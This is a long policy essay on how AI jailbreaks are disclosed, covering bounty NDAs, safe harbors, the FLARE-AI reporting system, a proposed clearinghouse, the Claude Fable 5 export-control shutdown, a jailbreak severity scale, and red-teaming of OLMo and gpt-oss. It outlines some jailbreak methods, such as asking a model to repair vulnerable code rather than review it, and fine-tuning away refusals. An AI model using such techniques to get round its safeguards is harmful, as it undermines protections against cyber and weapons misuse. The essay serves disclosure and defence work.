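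Keeping a jailbreak secret can be reasonable even after it has been fixed. Slight variants of an old attack beat the Go program KataGo. If they can also beat the filters around language models, a description of a fixed jailbreak helps attackers find the next one. The original jailbreak may also still work on a competitor's model, or on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The test materials also need protection. Anthropic gives participants a list of harmful questions and a model to attack. Publishing the list would spoil the test and show attackers which knowledge the company most wants to guard. Publishing a detailed rubric could also be dangerous, because it might reveal what a complete and accurate answer contains.

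Finally, an open channel could attract more reports than a company can check. In its conventional bounty programme, Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Reports are also three times as long on average, partly because people use AI agents to write them, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. OpenAI and Anthropic vet applicants, which keeps the number of reports down and avoids encouraging strangers to extract information about weapons.

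These arguments support hiding prompts, dangerous answers and test questions from the public, but they don't support hiding a jailbreak from another company whose model has the same weakness. That shared weakness is a reason to warn the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the current NDAs let a participant give that warning. Anthropic may use, share and publish what participants submit indefinitely, but a participant who wants to warn a competitor seems to need Anthropic's consent.

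The essay proposes narrower agreements. Finders would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but they could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the model or an agreed period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers would publish enough of their grading criteria for an expert to judge whether a report qualified, and would ideally let finders appeal to an independent specialist.

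Google already publishes some conventional security reports. From December 2026 it will automatically release those that earned a reward of $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. Doing the same with jailbreak reports would be risky if variants still worked, but a company could publish how many reports it had received, how serious the jailbreaks were and how long they took to fix.

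Broad NDAs also discourage some of the people the companies want to recruit. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent even if OpenAI rejected their reports. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Many jailbreakers publish on X instead, which gives the companies no time to prepare. An NDA that drives away capable testers can therefore make dangerous methods more public.

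Even with narrower agreements, someone would still have to decide how much detail is safe to publish. For some jailbreaks, a single sentence may give the method away. The company has an interest in saying as little as possible, while the finder wants credit for the discovery.

### Legal risks for testers

Anyone who tests a model without an invitation takes a legal risk. Probing for harmful answers usually violates the developer's usage policy, so the company may close the tester's account or threaten to sue. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, quotes a warning that the terms of service may also prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, and that broad interpretations of those terms can deter people from looking for flaws.

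A safe harbor would remove much of this risk, but a company's existing one may cover only conventional security research. If the company's security programme excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbor may exclude them too. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, lists safe harbor for security research and for AI research separately. Anthropic's old disclosure page there, which had been retired by May (Anthropic, 2026), showed safe harbor for security research as active and left the entry for AI research blank. Anthropic has since moved its vulnerability reporting to a new programme, whose terms may differ.

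Longpre and several colleagues began arguing for legal protection of good-faith AI research about two years before they released FLARE-AI. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises a second proposal, made in March 2025, under which testers would follow a checklist for responsible research, and developers would protect those who did and pay for useful reports. The argument is that independent researchers find problems that internal teams miss. If they stay away for fear of losing their accounts or going to court, people with worse intentions will still look for the same weaknesses.

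A safe harbor must not protect someone who extracts weapon instructions and then claims to have been testing. A company could therefore protect only testers who stop once they have shown that the jailbreak works, report it promptly and keep the dangerous answers private.

Some independent testers have adopted their own rules. The evaluation organisation Transluce reports security vulnerabilities to the developer before publishing anything, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. But the policy defines a security vulnerability as a problem that has a specific and feasible fix. Google and Barton-Cooper disagree about whether jailbreaks have such fixes, so a tester following the policy might first have to decide who is right.

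In the United States, people who report jailbreaks have only partial protection, and it depends heavily on the company. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office has made exemptions for research, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited. An exemption also does not stop a company from closing an account that breached its terms. The safe-harbor recommendation in CISA's joint guide is only advice, so a company can decline to protect people who jailbreak its models.

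If a tester gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material, keeping or submitting the evidence may be a crime, and a company's promise cannot make it legal. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems include a warning about this.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

FLARE-AI began with a survey of 12 systems that developers, security bodies and incident databases run for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had from seven to 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know about the developers' channels, and more still did not know that they could go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

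The survey makes public disclosure of jailbreaks look easier than it is. Its count of nine forms that allow public disclosure includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's forms for conventional vulnerabilities, but the survey does not include the two companies' private biological bounties. The coordination it records also seldom seems to extend to a developer's competitors.

Between June and August 2025 the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI. Testers wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. A developer needs to know which version of a model failed and how the tester accessed it, but most forms record only the model's name. Security researchers also tried early versions of the reporting system by submitting real flaws they had already found.

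The resulting form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system refers the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields and can add more detail in up to 30.

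FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. It uses the models and products named in the report to suggest recipients, which may include developers, coordinators, government agencies and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, and can also download the file and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unrepaired weaknesses that attackers could steal.

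One possible recipient is VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there will review a report from FLARE-AI and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also publish advisories and assign CVE numbers. A route like this would have saved Barton-Cooper from having to find the right person at every company himself.

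Zhu and colleagues released a demonstration version of FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. It delivered reports to only a few organisations. Neither they nor Carnegie Mellon University has said how many reports it has delivered or how many fixes have resulted. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports that specialists expect difficulty filtering out irrelevant reports and getting support from bodies with enough authority to validate the rest. It also describes an American bill that would have the standards agency NIST write rules for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database.

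FLARE-AI mainly solves the problem of delivering reports. It can send the same report to five companies, but none of them has to reply, agree on how serious the jailbreak is or fix anything.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle reports of these jailbreaks. It would accept reports throughout the year, check submitters' identities, and grade each jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all the affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. During the embargo it would help the developers share repairs, such as by hosting examples for training their filters. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them a bounty, and release figures on how common and serious jailbreaks were and how long each model took to repair.

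Member companies would pay for the bounties, but the essay does not say who would pay the staff and specialists. Relying on the companies would be awkward because the clearinghouse would sometimes have to embarrass them. Charging members a fixed annual fee would be safer than charging them for each jailbreak, which would give them a reason to want fewer reports accepted. Public money would make the clearinghouse more independent of the companies but less independent of governments.

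Keeping the reports secret would be harder than it is for FLARE-AI. A clearinghouse can't grade a jailbreak without seeing how it works and what the model answered, so its collection of reports would be a target for thieves. The proposed identity checks and confidentiality agreements would restrain the people who submit reports, but not an intruder or a careless employee at one of the companies. The risk of a leak would grow with every company the clearinghouse notified.

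It could reduce that risk by telling most developers only that a certain kind of attack existed, and giving the full method to those whose models were vulnerable. Its staff would have to test the models to find out which were vulnerable, so they would need accounts, expertise and a safe harbor of their own. Open-weight models would complicate the embargo, since old copies would still be vulnerable when it ended.

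The companies have different reasons to join a clearinghouse. OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for jailbreaks, and a competitor that pays nothing would benefit if they shared what they learned. A clearinghouse could spread that cost and bring in reports from testers who refuse to sign the current NDAs, but the two companies would give up control over grading and publication. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would take on a new expense. Any company might worry that a record of unfixed jailbreaks could help someone sue it.

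Companies can also share information without a clearinghouse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged an information-sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. An agreement among developers could spread fixes quickly, but it would not give an outside finder a place to report a jailbreak or an independent judgement of its severity.

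A clearinghouse would have difficulty influencing companies that refused to join. CERT/CC's publication deadline puts pressure on software vendors, but a clearinghouse could not responsibly publish a working method for obtaining weapon instructions. It could announce that a company had left a severe jailbreak unrepaired for two months, so that customers and officials could respond, but attackers would also learn which model to try.

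If such a body had existed in October 2025, Barton-Cooper could have sent it his report when xAI failed to respond. Its staff would not have needed xAI's cooperation to confirm the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and warn the companies whose models were vulnerable, but they could not have made xAI fix Grok.

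## Claude Fable 5: a government cuts off access over a reported jailbreak

A clearinghouse could not force a company to fix its model, but a government may be able to make the company withdraw it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak in one of them, Claude Fable 5. In response, Anthropic shut down both models worldwide. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

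The other model was Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying network but fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use such models to find and repair vulnerabilities. Everyone else could use Fable 5, so the case for releasing it depended on its filters, which were supposed to block dangerous security work.

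### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had found a narrower way past the safeguards.

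Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter at length. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, timed the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m.

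Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

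Anthropic's statements and Lutnick's letters establish these dates, and a US official confirmed the first letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). How Amazon's finding reached the government is less certain, because most accounts come from anonymous sources.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon. In their account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

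The warning looks more deliberate in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which says that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report and that at least five other companies also called. It is also unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source, first quoted by Politico, who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. In its public statement, Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

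Accounts of Friday also differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Decoder reports the 90 minutes began with the evening letter. David Sacks, who advises the White House, gave the government's version under his own name. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* summarises his account, in which the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused.

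The Executive Brief also repeats a claim from Semafor's unnamed sources that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a good reason to hurry, but the report did not say what evidence the officials had.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty expert who objected to the companies' NDAs. She has said that Anthropic is not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026). Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several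 manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work. Programmers need a model that can find a bug, fix it and check the fix, so she argues that removing the behaviour would make the model worse for them. But the same work can help an attacker, because a script that shows a vulnerability is gone from one machine may also show how to exploit it on an unpatched one.

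On 12 June Anthropic said that it had seen the technique used to identify a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that no jailbreak disclosed to it had led to a harmful result. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's finding was therefore somewhat more serious than Anthropic first indicated, though still far from a universal jailbreak.

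Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little or nothing away from attackers, particularly since Kimi K2.7 is open-weight and the same order could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded.

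Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. Moussouris shares Anthropic's view of other models but does not describe testing them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon's researchers found the same behaviour in every leading model they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Amazon's own. That would be strong support because Amazon raised the alarm, but the newsletter's account is secondhand. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether the government had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. A government comparison would have been more convincing than Anthropic's.

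Even a perfect comparison would have covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Amazon's technique might have let Fable 5 succeed on harder code where the weaker models would have failed. Anthropic says that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but its tests could not rule out the possibility that it did.

### The government's concern and its legal power

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a jailbreak of Fable 5 is more dangerous than one of GPT-5.5 because it may give the user access to one of the best hacking systems in existence. This would explain why the government treated the two models differently. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April (CNAS, 2026), but the model was still on the market in June.

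Another source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the jailbreak as isolated instead of pausing access or starting on a fix. The government had reason to be cautious if it doubted the safeguards and could not quickly find out how much the technique could bypass. It did not have to prove that the jailbreak was catastrophic to justify a pause.

The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to selected partners. The government may have had another reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic got approval to give an earlier version of Mythos to 111 organisations, then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. According to the *Post*, the National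 Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

Anthropic and the administration were also in a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court. Herrera and Nolan treat the dispute as background and do not show that it led to the order.

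Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

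The order's legality depends largely on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code, and the department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay gives both as reasons to doubt that access counts as a release.

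The government could reply that a foreign company might copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of its answers. The essay calls this argument unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. Lutnick's choice of regulation was also odd, because it concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, while his order covered foreigners of every nationality.

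One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the process before a House committee. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said such letters, unlike ordinary licences, did not need approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process.

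### The repair and its cost

Fable 5's filters include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. It blocks prohibited work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits to test a client's defences. Low-risk work includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and benign work includes debugging and installing patches.

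The classifiers are designed to block much of the low-risk work and some of the benign work, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter should therefore get only something probably harmless. Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got into this margin and no further.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier would stop variants of the technique, and KataGo's retraining fell short against variants of the attack it was meant to stop. Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

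When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, the weaker model that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so some users may get the same help as before. Passing requests to Opus 4.8 makes sense if the purpose is to keep people from using abilities that only Fable 5 has, and it leaves honest programmers with a model that can do much of their work.

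The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic does not say how many more. Moussouris complains of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a classifier intervened when Fable 5 was asked about research on jailbreaks, and Opus 4.8 took over. Attackers can look for another jailbreak or use a different model, so much of the inconvenience falls on people doing legitimate work.

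Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not mention CAISI confirming the 99 per cent figure, although Resilient Cyber says that CAISI did. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it weakens the government's case, because Kessler told the House committee that Commerce assessed such risks at CAISI, and CAISI apparently thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

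### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four axes.

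| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Expert-level answers, or help that greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack or target does it work for? | One technique that works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | A technique that works on the first or second try |
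| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | A technique that is already public |

The assessor starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can't lower this level but may raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or if it has produced something exceptionally harmful. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

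Anthropic also applies the scale to Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in a widely used logging component. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. But the jailbreak would score zero for breadth if it worked for no other vulnerability, and zero for discoverability if a trusted finder kept it confidential. The total could then be too low for such a dangerous discovery, so the assessor could raise the level.

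If the same jailbreak led a model to Log4Shell today, it would be rated CJS-0. The model would be doing exactly the same thing, but every scanner now detects the vulnerability, so attackers could find it without the model and the capability gain would be zero.

By this standard, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also be CJS-0, provided that Anthropic is right about the weaker models. Moussouris thinks nobody can usefully fix the behaviour, which would normally be a reason to raise the level, but scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. Most of the original disagreement remains, because the government and Anthropic would still have to decide which models to compare with Fable 5, on which tasks, and who should run the tests.

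Comparing a model with existing tools also lets careless competitors lower a jailbreak's score. If one company releases a dangerous open-weight model, a jailbreak that extracts the same abilities from another company's model may drop to CJS-0. That is reasonable for judging how much harm a recall would prevent. But every developer could excuse a weakness by pointing to another developer's, even though together they had made attacks easier.

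Discoverability also causes a problem, because a company can keep a jailbreak's severity score low by keeping the jailbreak secret. Publishing the technique rightly raises the score, since more attackers can then use it, but a low score should not be a reason to delay the repair.

Resilient Cyber compares the draft jailbreak scale with CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software vulnerabilities. American federal agencies used CVSS for years to decide what to repair first, but its scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. CISA has since replaced the agencies' CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that considers more factors. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap to CVSS because it does not consider where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's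 servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

The newsletter also objects that the companies writing the scale make the models it will be used to judge. It would prefer a scale from an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a rival scoring system called AIVSS. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased. Anthropic describes its own scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism.

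### The terms of Fable 5's return

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when the controls ended. It will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them. It will promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

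Lutnick's letter of 30 June describes the commitments more briefly, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The letter also reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. The firm points out that the letter neither defines when this would happen nor gives Anthropic a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic also started an open HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned. Its older bounty covered only universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one like Amazon's would not have qualified. A team will monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Under the draft scale, Anthropic would start putting temporary defences in place as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was in the most severe class.

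The order also put pressure on other developers. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Spencer Fane says the government had requested the limited release, so the government apparently got one without issuing an export order. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow President Trump's 2 June executive order, which sets up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release.

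### Stopping a model before the facts are clear

The government could stop Fable 5 so quickly because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled or rented. Anthropic shut the model down less than five hours after receiving the letter, but bringing it back took two and a half weeks. A 90-minute deadline left no time to train and test a new classifier, so Anthropic could realistically meet it only by taking the model offline.

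A short pause could still have been reasonable while engineers checked how far the technique went. Other Anthropic models remained available, and the error message Willison received told him to use Opus 4.8. But some businesses had built Fable 5 into their products, and Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding vulnerabilities before attackers could find them. Resilient Cyber reports that some business customers began moving to cheaper open-weight models during the suspension. If so, the order pushed some users towards models that the government has even less power to control.

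The government could have left Mythos 5 with the partners it had already approved, or required Anthropic to block all security work on Fable 5 for a few days. Either order would have been narrower. Limiting access by nationality was a poor response to a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but export law probably made that restriction the easiest to impose. A better emergency order would expire after a fixed period unless the government produced test results to justify extending it.

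Officials had reason to keep Amazon's method from the public, but not from Anthropic, which had to fix the weakness. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June it had received only verbal evidence and had to guess which report had prompted the order. Gizmodo notes that Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. Most people arguing about the order, on either side, could not check the evidence. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, but according to Moussouris, her colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's report.

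Amazon had conflicting interests in what happened to Fable 5. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but it also makes competing models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to welcome its trouble. Nothing in the published accounts shows that Amazon exaggerated the jailbreak, and Amazon had told Anthropic first, as whoever finds a flaw should in coordinated disclosure.

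Competitors are well placed to find jailbreaks because they have the expertise and computing power, so excluding them would be a mistake. Anyone can check a technical finding by repeating the test, whatever the finder's motives. The government could have asked CAISI to run Amazon's test on Fable 5 and several other models before Lutnick sent the letter. It could also have required Amazon to declare its investment and its competing products, and given Anthropic a day to answer the report in writing.

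## OLMo and gpt-oss: open models tested by invited outsiders

Few people who argued about Fable 5 had read the report that started the dispute. The developers of OLMo and gpt-oss, two downloadable language models, instead invited outsiders to attack their models and paid for the best findings. Neither model is superhuman in general, but both cases show what outsiders can find in an open model and how little its developer can do about it afterwards.

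### Two days at DEF CON

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, developed OLMo. In August 2024, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, spent two days looking for flaws in the model. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Several of these researchers judged the reports, so the paper is an insiders' account, though a candid one.

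The event was a trial of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the scheme for which Cattell and colleagues devised their broad definition of a flaw. A developer publishes an extended model card, which describes what the model is for, how well it should perform, and which known problems the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. Anyone who finds the model behaving differently from the card can submit sample prompts and the faulty answers. The developer checks that the samples support the complaint, then decides whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the finder can't see. The developer keeps the samples from accepted reports and reruns them on later versions to check whether the problem has returned.

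A developer could avoid most complaints under this scheme by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause to prevent this. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, reports about that purpose would count even if the model card never mentioned it. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

At DEF CON, the organisers deliberately promised far too much in OLMo's model card. They claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a second model, WildGuard, filtered out the harmful ones. Participants had to show that a problem was important, was supported by their evidence, and contradicted the card.

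Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. Volunteers helped participants make their case, but McGregor and colleagues do not describe any appeals to an independent panel, so the event did not test that part of the scheme.

### A bad answer or a flaw?

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common problem was that a participant had demonstrated a known kind of failure only once, usually with a single prompt. One failure proved little. If a filter's card gives a block rate of 95 per cent for harmful requests, one request that gets through is consistent with the card, but a phrase that gets 60 out of 100 through is not. The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not report only the failures.

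During the first day the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants responded with single-prompt jailbreaks in bulk, and by evening the judges had stopped paying for them. One security engineer complained about this but went on to earn $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

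The reports also revealed a mistake in how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent it to OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore, instead of refusing it outright. Some of the jailbreaks may therefore have worked because of this arrangement and would fail in a product that used the same weights with a stricter filter. Other products might use OLMo with no filter at all. Testing one arrangement gives only limited evidence about the others, and the developer of an open model does not choose which one a product uses.

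### Changing the card instead of the model

One participant, a policy researcher, asked OLMo for legal advice. It readily answered, and some of its answers were wrong or made up. Legal advice seemed to fall under "all common uses", so the judges accepted the flaw and changed the card to say that OLMo was not suitable for legal advice. The Allen Institute already had a similar warning in other documentation that the participants had not received.

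Changing the card was a natural remedy because the scheme defines a flaw as a mismatch between the card and the model, so correcting either one removes it. Retraining would have taken much longer than two days and might not have worked. The new wording also described the model more accurately. A company making software for lawyers could read it and choose another model, or have a person check every citation.

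McGregor and colleagues say the change makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat two earlier incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing invented cases. They do not measure whether anyone reads the card. Both incidents involved other companies' chatbots, and a lawyer who uses a product built on OLMo may never learn which model it uses.

McGregor and colleagues also discuss a stricter kind of card, which would list only the uses a developer supports and treat all others as unsupported. Most developers instead advertise a general-purpose model and rule out particular uses after something goes wrong. They also suggest that a developer without the experts to judge reports about medicine, for example, should exclude medical use and train the model to refuse it. The refusal is more useful than the written exclusion to people using a finished product, because they have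 not seen the card.

### Testing gpt-oss before release

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The smaller one runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release the company could not add safeguards to people's copies or revoke access. OpenAI therefore tried to find out before release how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model.

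*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, that is, trained the finished model further. The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

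OpenAI compared both versions with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3. The hacking version scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

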